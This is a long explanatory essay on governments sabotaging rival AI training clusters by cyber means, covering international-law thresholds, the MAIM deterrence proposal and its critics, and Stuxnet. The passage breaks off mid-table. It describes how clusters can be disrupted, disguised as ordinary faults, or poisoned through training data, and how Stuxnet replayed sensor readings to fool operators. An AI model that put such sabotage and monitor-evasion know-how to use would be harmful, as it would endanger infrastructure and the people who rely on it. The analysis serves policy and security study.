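# Cyber sabotage of AI infrastructure as an alternative to bombing it

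## What a training cluster is and which legal lines an attack on it can cross

Cyber sabotage of AI infrastructure means using computer networks to interfere with the machines, software or data that a developer needs to build an AI system. A government may fear that a rival's AI project could give the rival a decisive military advantage or produce a system that nobody controls, but it has no authority over a laboratory in another country. If it decides to stop the project anyway, cyber sabotage is an option between protest and bombing.

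Bombing a data centre is possible. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The usual precedent for sabotage without bombing is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 after it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. To judge whether a similar operation could delay an AI project, one needs to know how developers train AI models. The lawful responses open to the project's home state depend on what the operation did there.

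### How a training cluster works

A training cluster is a group of thousands of AI chips, with their power and cooling, connected by a fast network to train a single model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. According to Help Net Security, a standard cabinet holds 32 of them, so 32,000 chips fill about a thousand cabinets. Any cabinet that draws more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, and older data centres cannot run such equipment without rebuilding. An owner who loses the building therefore cannot simply move the surviving chips to an ordinary data centre.

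The rest of the cluster is information. Training software divides the work among the chips and combines their results. The training data is the mass of text and other material the model learns from. The model weights are the numbers that training produces. They make up the finished model, and the owner stores them as files.

A training run repeats one cycle many times. The chips pass a batch of data through the model, calculate how far off its predictions were and how much each weight contributed to the error, combine these results across the cluster, and adjust the weights. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training runs, notes that a run can occupy a cluster for months. Because the chips work in step, a single failed GPU can halt the entire job, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed.

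Training runs often halt. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91 per cent probability that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs will break down about every three hours, counting GPU failures alone. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted at a similar rate, every three hours on average over 54 days, or about 430 times in all, according to *GoCkpt* (2025).

Developers cope by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which an interrupted run can resume. A checkpoint holds the weights, the running record of past corrections that shapes the next one, and whatever else the software needs to continue. When Google trained PaLM, it copied the model's state into memory every ten minutes and made full saves at set intervals. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps light copies in a machine's own memory and in that of its neighbours, and moves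 heavy ones to remote storage, where they can survive the loss of the whole cluster. The system completed a save in under ten seconds, but it was tested only on models of up to 40 billion weights, far smaller than the largest now in use. Restarting takes longer than saving. Rebuilding the network connections among 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds, according to a figure cited in *FFTrainer*, and loading the checkpoint adds tens of seconds more.

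This is mostly discouraging for a saboteur. An interruption that leaves the hardware and checkpoints intact resembles those that operators already handle several times a day, and they lose the work since the last save plus the time to restart. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model improves by trial and reward, has similar protection. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system, WeChat-YATT, that can resume from its checkpoints on a different number of GPUs. If that holds at the largest scale, disabling half a cluster would slow a project without ending it. But frequent genuine faults also make covert sabotage, meaning interference that passes for a fault or leaves its author unknown, easier to hide. *GoCkpt* reports that Alibaba found restarting fixed 73 per cent of failures, and an operator whose job is running again has little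 reason to check whether someone caused the failure.

An outsider could disturb a cluster at each of its layers:

- Chips may arrive late, or arrive with defects, if someone interferes with their supply.
- A fault in the network cuts the exchange of results and so halts the job.
- When cooling fails, operators have to shut the machines down before heat damages them.
- Power can fail inside the site or on the grid that feeds it.
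- Altered software can stop a run or make it compute the wrong thing.
- Contaminated training data can plant a flaw in the model, and the number of bad samples this takes stays nearly constant however large the data set is, according to research that Help Net Security cites.
- Someone who erases stored weights or checkpoints forces the owner back to an older copy, or to the beginning.

The same article describes work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, who count cyber attacks on power and cooling controls among the ways to degrade a rival's computing capacity. They add that such attacks leave less evidence of who acted than a strike does. Their model maps relationships without simulating them, so it gives no estimate of how much capacity a rival would lose or for how long.

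### Stopping the work, destroying equipment, spoiling the result

Interference at any of these layers can stop the work, destroy equipment or spoil the result. The owner notices a stoppage at once, and it lasts only until the operators clear the fault and restart. To delay a project for months by stoppages alone, an attacker would have to cause them repeatedly, and the repetition would arouse suspicion.

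Destroying equipment sets the owner back until replacements arrive, which may take a long time for a country that cannot make its own chips. Destruction is also the effect that most resembles an airstrike.

If an attack spoils the result instead, the run may still finish on schedule but produce a model that performs badly or contains a hidden fault. Checkpoints help less in this case because every copy saved after the corruption began also contains it. *SCOUT* makes the general point that a cluster cannot return to useful work until its operators have found a clean recovery point. The attacker may also never learn whether the corruption worked. If the attacker's motive was fear of a dangerous AI system, a faulty one that its owner trusts and uses is a poor outcome.

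Lawyers sort cyber operations in a similar way. In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland sets out competing views on which operations count as "attacks" under the law of armed conflict. The narrower views require injury, physical damage, or at least a loss of function that requires replacing components. Broader views also include cases where equipment no longer does its job but is physically intact, or even where data is corrupted. Each view has some support among states. This dispute concerns conduct in war; peacetime law uses other tests but draws the same distinctions.

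### Four legal lines and the answers they permit

No treaty deals specifically with cyber operations between states, so governments apply general international law and publish statements on how they interpret it. By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had issued their own position or joined the European Union's, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of a paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). That survey does not cover China, a likely party to any dispute over AI.

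The lowest line is a violation of sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Most allies would consider an operation a violation if it caused physical damage or injury on another state's soil, but not if its effects were negligible. They judge everything in between case by case, which probably includes halting a training run for a day. The United Kingdom, with some American support, regards sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a state can break. On the British view, a brief and harmless interruption would be lawful unless it crossed one of the higher lines.

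Prohibited intervention is more serious. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, gave the standard definition in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which concerned American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The court held that an intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion to affect choices that each state may make freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The allies' usual example is tampering with an election. Whether to develop advanced AI looks like a similarly free choice, and an overt cyberattack accompanied by a demand to stop would be coercive under any interpretation. Covert sabotage fits the definition less well, because a government that blames bad luck for a failed training run has not given in to anyone. It has still lost the ability to carry out its decision, and whether that loss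 amounts to coercion is debatable. It is also not obvious that sabotaging a private company's cluster coerces the state at all.

The use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids, is a higher threshold than intervention. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court treated funding the rebels as intervention only, but arming and training them as force. For cyber operations, the allies ask whether the effects are comparable to those of conventional force. Germany stated in 2021 that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations do not meet this threshold, and Brazil observed the same year that no state was known to have claimed that a cyberattack breached the rule; both statements appear in CCDCOE's *Use of force*. Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. Japan understands these as one state's announcement that it will use force unless another accepts its demands, so a public threat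 to wreck a cluster could itself be unlawful if wrecking it would count as force.

The highest line is an armed attack, which gives a state the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. France adds that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. Halting a training run is almost entirely reversible if the run can resume from a checkpoint.

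The victim may respond more strongly to a graver act. It may use retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful step such as expelling diplomats, whether or not the saboteur has broken international law. If the saboteur has violated its sovereignty or intervened unlawfully, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop, not to punish it. Countermeasures may differ in kind from the original wrong, so the victim may answer a cyber operation by suspending a trade obligation. They may not involve force, which the 2001 articles on state responsibility, adopted by the UN's International Law Commission, expressly exclude. The same limit applies to a victim of force below the level of an armed attack. Only an armed attack permits a forcible reply, by cyber or conventional means, and then only as far as defence requires.

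Under the majority reading, therefore, a state could damage a foreign cluster unlawfully without giving the victim a right to respond with force. The United States rejects this reading and holds that every unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence. Anyone sabotaging an American cluster would have to take that position into account, and the United States could hardly deny the same right to a country whose cluster it had damaged.

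The saboteur would also need a legal justification, and few are available. Force is lawful only with the consent of the state concerned, with the authority of the UN Security Council, or in self-defence, and training a model is not in itself an armed attack. A state may take countermeasures only if the other side has already broken an obligation, and no general treaty forbids a state to build a powerful AI system. The remaining option is the plea of necessity, which excuses an unlawful act committed to avert a grave and imminent peril. States accept it only narrowly, and the 2001 articles do not let it excuse aggression. A government that feared a foreign project would have to show that disaster was close, probably using intelligence it would prefer not to publish.

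### The Tallinn Manual

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from the Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts restate how international law applies to cyber operations. Hostile cyber operations against Estonia in 2007 prompted the project. Michael Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* that government lawyers across NATO could not say whether those operations amounted to an armed attack. The CCDCOE began the project in 2009 with Schmitt, an American professor of international law, as director. The first edition, published in 2013, covered the gravest operations, those that involve force or take place in war. The second, written by nineteen experts and published in 2017, added the everyday incidents below those thresholds.

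The Manual is not legally binding. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any government. Its influence comes from states that choose to adopt its reasoning. Schmitt finds that nearly all the governments that have addressed the use of force in detail follow some variant of its approach. He is judging his own project, but the German and Dutch statements endorse the Manual by name.

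A third edition is in preparation. The CCDCOE launched it in 2021 as a five-year project, again under Schmitt, to take account of what states have since done and declared. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual on cyber operations* (2025) announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for this edition. Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, an undated biography of one of the edition's general editors, calls the project ongoing. The new edition had apparently not come out by early October 2026, so the 2017 text remains the current one, although it is older than most of the national positions. Where the two differ, the national positions carry more weight, because customary law is made by the practice and legal convictions of states rather than the opinions of experts.

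## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for sabotaging a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper was published in March 2025. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side strikes first because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, if any state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

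The proposal defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might be able to disable other countries' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the system. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, and promises would not reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. They see the greatest danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, because a lead of a few months could then grow too large to close.

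Wildeford and Delaney reject this premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They note that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model, and might keep its nuclear forces safe from a more advanced opponent. A recursion could widen the six-month gap, but that doesn't explain how the leader would prevent theft or disarm a nuclear power. Still, a government that fears domination may resort to sabotage even if the fear is unjustified.

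MAIM is both a forecast that states will sabotage threatening projects and a recommendation that they organise the threat of sabotage so that they seldom have to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states score 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the prospect of sabotage reduces the lone racer's expected score from 4 to below 3, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Sabotage that only slows the racer may leave that score above 3, in which case the threat would not deter racing.

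### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from small and secret to large and open. The first rung is espionage, which a state would use to learn how far its rival has come and what to target. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, or degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly compare this rung with Stuxnet, but the two are similar mostly in being concealed, since Stuxnet broke machinery and most of the paper's examples corrupt information.

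If secrecy proves too limiting, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants that supply it. The next steps are physical attacks on data centres and then broader hostilities, which may extend to targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis points out that the last step adds a different kind of deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. The earlier steps rely on deterrence by denial, in which the rival fears that its project will fail. Attacks on other assets are deterrence by punishment, because they would leave the rival worse off even if the project succeeded.

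Hendrycks and colleagues consider kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" if states improve their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks. The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without interference, so a disappointing model need not arouse suspicion. Some cyberattacks also leave few traces and would cause less diplomatic damage than a missile strike. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. These are good reasons to try cyberattacks first, but they do not show that a cyberattack would delay a large project for long. If it would not, kinetic attacks become necessary after all.

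### What states would have to do

Under the proposal, governments would prepare cyberattacks on AI projects in advance and make the escalation ladder known, so that each side understands the other's readiness to act and does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways a rival could take for a drastic escalation. They would also accept inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give each side the leverage to demand inspection, and hope technical verification will eventually reduce the reliance on spying.

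Publishing the ladder could itself breach the UN Charter's ban on threats of force. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object on similar grounds, calling the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this phrase and reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect norms to change once governments grasp the stakes, as they did for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about that, but their self-defence argument fails under present law because training a model is not an armed attack.

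### Red lines and speed

A threat can only deter if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI development has no equivalent event. The leading state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that capabilities advance together, so a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers also cannot predict how good a model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training.

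Hendrycks and Khoja propose a definite red line, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems autonomously engineers the next generation. They also argue that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Governments could clarify the line through continuing talks. If talks failed, limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

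Deterrence can tolerate vagueness. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which is more cautious because it does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down. But both sides can recognise a blackout or an aircraft over a border. AI systems take over research gradually, inside buildings that foreign governments cannot enter, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun. Limited sabotage is also a poor warning if it is covert, because operators may mistake the damage for another hardware fault.

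Abecassis also doubts that a rival would have time to react. If a recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks, the rival might not identify it before it ended. He argues that even if it took longer, waiting until automated researchers are at work means reacting at the last possible moment. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, but they cite none, and nobody has yet observed a full recursion.

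Their fallback is more persuasive. If a recursion proves to be too late as a trigger, inspections could support an earlier one with a wider margin of safety. Abecassis also recommends an earlier trigger, and suggests the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can observe both far more easily than research progress. But such a line would also restrict a great deal of AI development that threatens nobody, so a state would give up more by respecting it.

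### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold examines the difficulty of detecting a rival's progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Development is also spread over many sites, and Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. Espionage also creates friction, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the work as well.

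A government could misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing for superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act. A government that fears missing a real threat more than attacking a harmless project has a reason to attack early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to attack even earlier.

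Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but argue that the race to superintelligence creates this problem with or without MAIM. This only partly answers the objection. Governments would misjudge each other anyway, but one that has prepared its attacks and staked its reputation on using them may act on a misjudgement sooner. Inspections would help, and the threat of sabotage is meant to secure them, but Abecassis points out that without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which he considers unprecedented and close to blackmail.

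Weak security at the laboratories weakens Arnold's objection somewhat. Delaney expects China to be able to follow technical work inside American projects. Arnold believes American agencies would find it much harder to infiltrate Chinese laboratories than China would to infiltrate American ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. China could therefore use a threat that depends on such knowledge more easily than the United States could, which is awkward for a scheme of mutual deterrence.

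### The cost of halting

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would change a determined state's decision. In another passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state is essentially as badly off if it halts its AI development as it is if rivals sabotage it, because it loses the programme either way. It might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the objection more exact. The paper uses it for a nuclear first strike, where I is the cost of the attempt, π its chance of success, D the damage that the attacker suffers if it fails, and V* the smallest prize that makes the attempt worthwhile:

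V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

In the nuclear case, D is enormous and a secure retaliatory force keeps π near zero, so hardly any prize is large enough to justify the risk. The same calculation can apply to a state that races under the threat of sabotage, if π is the chance that its project survives. If the state loses only its investment, I, when the project fails, then D is zero and the threshold falls to I/π. Suppose the project costs $100 billion and has a one in ten chance of surviving. Any prize worth more than $1 trillion then justifies the attempt, and a government that believed in superintelligence would value it at far more than that. To deter such a government, its rivals would have to make sabotage almost certain to succeed or add a punishment beyond the loss of the project.

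In the model, nuclear-style deterrence fails in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches humans across cognitive work) because the loser could not strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals disable the project before anyone has won. In their view, the threat can therefore deter even if nobody can attribute the sabotage. Their reply does not answer Rehman and colleagues, whose objection concerns what the racing state loses when its project is disabled.

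Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps racing. They would attach it to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion (autonomous AI research), so that the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. This is their best reply. A state loses as much by complying as by being sabotaged only if it must give up its whole programme. If it gives up autonomous AI research but keeps the rest, it loses much less than a state whose clusters stop working. But the red line must be clear enough for the state to know what it may keep. The early red lines that are easiest to monitor forbid more, so the loss from complying with them is closer to the loss from sabotage.

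Two further replies are weaker. The first is that a rival that wants to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its clusters, leaving less for research. But that protection would also lower the chance of successful sabotage, and a rich state may think it worth the expense. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate will have revealed its intentions, so other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". In practice, that means escalating towards kinetic attacks or broader hostilities, which MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

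### Delay or defeat

Much therefore depends on how far sabotage can reduce a project's chance of success. Abecassis expects it only to delay projects. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a sound checkpoint. An attack on hardware would probably destroy only part of it before someone cut the power. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyber operations or even kinetic strikes halt development. The exercises are weak evidence about what real attacks could do, because participants act on the organisers' assumptions and, as Abecassis admits, the sample is small.

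Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development highly vulnerable because data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily, powerful states could block fragile chip supply chains for months or years, and most laboratories have lax security. The size of the data centres matters mainly to someone planning an airstrike, and a supply blockade need not involve a computer network. Lax security does help a cyber saboteur get in, but it does not show that the saboteur could keep a cluster out of action. They therefore make a stronger case for vulnerability to airstrikes and blockades, which MAIM hopes to avoid, than for vulnerability to cyber sabotage.

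Delaney, who had criticised the proposal with Wildeford, later estimated the probabilities involved. He assumes that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that sets American development back by at least six months, and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will give way rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown of six months or more. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the Chinese actions he considers range from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, so the chance that cyber operations alone would suffice must be lower.

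### The Threat of Sabotage regime and its alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes four possible futures. In one, called "Threat of Sabotage", AI progress stays slow because countries interfere with each other's projects or threaten to. This situation could arise without any agreement. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high, as they do for an American national project to reach superintelligence first, but they consider it less likely to end in a loss of control over AI.

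Under the proposal, stability depends on a country being able to detect and stop dangerous work in less time than a rival needs to complete it in secret, known as the rival's breakout time. Today's large training runs are relatively easy to detect and disrupt, but a dangerous advance that needed only a little further training of an existing model might be harder to detect and to disrupt. Sabotage may also become harder with use, as each side repairs the weaknesses that earlier attacks exposed. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups but poor enough to let rival governments watch and interfere, and any laboratory would find that balance hard to maintain.

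Barnett and Scher suggest that agreements could make the regime more stable, for instance by opening projects to monitoring, banning data centres in bunkers or submarines, or dismantling some of the infrastructure to lengthen breakout times. With enough of these measures, it would resemble the arrangement they prefer, an international "off switch" that lets governments jointly halt dangerous AI work. Some versions of that idea include the use of force. Abecassis recalls that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a step towards enforceable agreements, since states are unlikely to accept a halt unless someone can detect and stop violations.

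Other proposals try to make sabotage less attractive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, argues for deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals of its restraint so that they see no need for preventive action. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, combines the last two approaches in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse, conceal and harden American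 facilities in case the promise failed. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as a sign of hostile intent.

Mazarr sees little evidence that either the American or the Chinese government has adopted the reasoning behind MAIM. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as the most capable model. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and in many steps, so neither side would have a single moment to attack. He allows that this could change if one clear threshold appeared and a government believed it was about to lose.

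## Stuxnet: what the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges did and did not achieve

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite Stuxnet as the model for covert sabotage of an AI project. The operation ran from about 2007 to 2010 against the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. It probably broke about a thousand centrifuges. Specialists still disagree about whether it slowed Iran's nuclear programme.

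### The plant at Natanz

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect at the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine separates very little, so engineers link many into a cascade. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes cascades of 164 machines in 15 stages at Natanz. The study, by a German specialist in industrial control systems, is one of the most detailed accounts of the Stuxnet code.

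Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on. It broke often. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the plant, put the normal failure rate at up to ten per cent a year. Iran could tolerate this because it built IR-1s faster than they broke.

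The attackers began with the protection system that kept a cascade of centrifuges running while individual machines failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it from the others and engineers replaced it. If too many machines in one stage were out of action, gas pressure rose in the rest, and an exhaust valve released the excess. According to Langner, Iran could not have enriched uranium continuously with such poor machines without this system.

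### How the code reached isolated machines

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the code inside. The first version spread to a computer only when an engineer opened a contaminated project file in the software used to program the plant's Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. The file could arrive on a laptop or a USB stick.

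It is uncertain who brought Stuxnet into Natanz. A Dutch newspaper claimed in January 2024 that a Dutch engineer working there had delivered the malware, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* (2024). Yahoo News had already pointed to a mechanic employed by a front company in 2019. Both are journalists' accounts of a secret operation, but they are consistent with the code, because the first version had to be carried in by someone with access to the right computers.

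The version the attackers released in 2009 could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. It used several zero-days (flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about) and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their carrier, or that the equipment they now wanted to reach was held by a contractor whose systems they could not infect directly.

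They therefore infected companies around the plant and waited. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that the security firm Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers hit between June 2009 and May 2010. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* adds that the spread began with ten computers. Contractors were less careful about security than the plant, and sooner or later their laptops and USB sticks would be connected to its most sensitive equipment. The people who carried the later version in probably didn't know they were doing so.

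### Raising the pressure

The first attack used the centrifuges' protection system to damage them. It was apparently active by late 2007 and closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The institute suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious.

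Before each attack, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop, so that the control room screens and any automatic alarms indicated normal operation. Meanwhile, it closed the valves that let gas out of the cascade but kept the supply open, so the pressure inside rose. It also appears to have kept the exhaust valves shut by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors.

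The code monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the pressure climbed high enough to solidify the gas. The attackers could have let that happen and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Langner concludes that their aim was to strain the rotors so that they broke early, perhaps long after the attack was over. Iranian engineers could have traced a sudden mass failure to its cause fairly easily, but they were used to rotors breaking one at a time.

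This precision made the attack fragile. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and the number of stages in its cascades, and either change would have made the code useless. Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage this first version did.

### Changing the speed

The 2009 version attacked the drives that turn the rotors and did not change the pressure. An IR-1 normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The code ordered the drives to speed up to 84,600 for 15 minutes and then returned control to the plant. About 27 days later it ordered them to slow almost to a stop and then return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days the cycle began again.

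The higher speed is close to the point at which the aluminium rotor flies apart. Slowing down is also dangerous, because the IR-1 runs above certain critical speeds at which the rotor vibrates violently, and the rotor can break each time it passes through one of them.

The drives may not have reached either extreme. Albright and colleagues calculate from the programmed rate of acceleration that a rotor would have been 2 to 6 per cent short of the maximum speed at the end of the 15 minutes, which might still have been fast enough to break it. They also estimate that the slowdown may have been so gradual that rotors lost less than a fifth of their normal speed. If so, the attack would have destroyed only some of the centrifuges in each round, which fits a strategy of attrition.

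According to Langner, Stuxnet hid this attack by suspending the controller's ordinary program, so the memory that supplied any display kept the last normal speed. This was enough because rotor speed hardly varies, so nobody expected the number to change. Many accounts say instead that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings, as it had in the first attack. The disguise was cruder than the first one, and staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

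### Discovery and spread

In 2007, somebody uploaded a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The second version was much easier to recognise as malicious because it used zero-days and could copy itself. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it in June 2010 and alerted the rest of the industry.

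Analysts took longer to work out Stuxnet's purpose. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec's technical report (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), describes the target as an industrial control system "likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or power plant". Analysts linked the code to Natanz through numbers it contained. One, a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, matched what officials had told Albright's institute about the IR-1 centrifuge. Langner notes that the second version still contained the first version's dormant code, and that without this oversight the first version's more sophisticated attack might never have come to light.

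By the end of September 2010 the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Infopackets' *Iran Confirms Nuclear System Hit By Virus* gives Iran's share as 58.85 per cent, which Symantec measured over three days that July. Indonesia had about 18 per cent and India about 8. Langner thinks Natanz's contractors took the worm to their other clients, whose networks connected to further companies abroad. He rules out the popular explanation that a programming error let the worm jump from an infected controller at Natanz to an engineer's laptop, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and nothing that could copy itself onto a computer.

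The damage elsewhere was comparatively slight because the sabotage code activated only on equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. But the attackers could not disable the worm on controllers it had already infected, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider cut off the servers from which they monitored and updated it.

Iran's government played down the attack. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier and that Iranian experts had stopped it from doing harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him by admitting that the software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Earlier that month Iran had briefly halted enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran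 Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. The halt could have been a response to damage or a chance to clean the control systems.

### How many centrifuges Iran lost

Nobody outside Iran has a direct count of the broken machines. The best evidence is the IAEA's regular reports, which record how many cascades were running in each part of the plant. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 IR-1s installed, the most to that date. The trouble was concentrated in a module of 18 cascades called A26. Albright and colleagues compiled the figures below. A cascade that is "spinning but idle" is under vacuum but receives no uranium.

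| Date | A26: enriching | A26: spinning but idle | A26: stopped | Whole plant: enriching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
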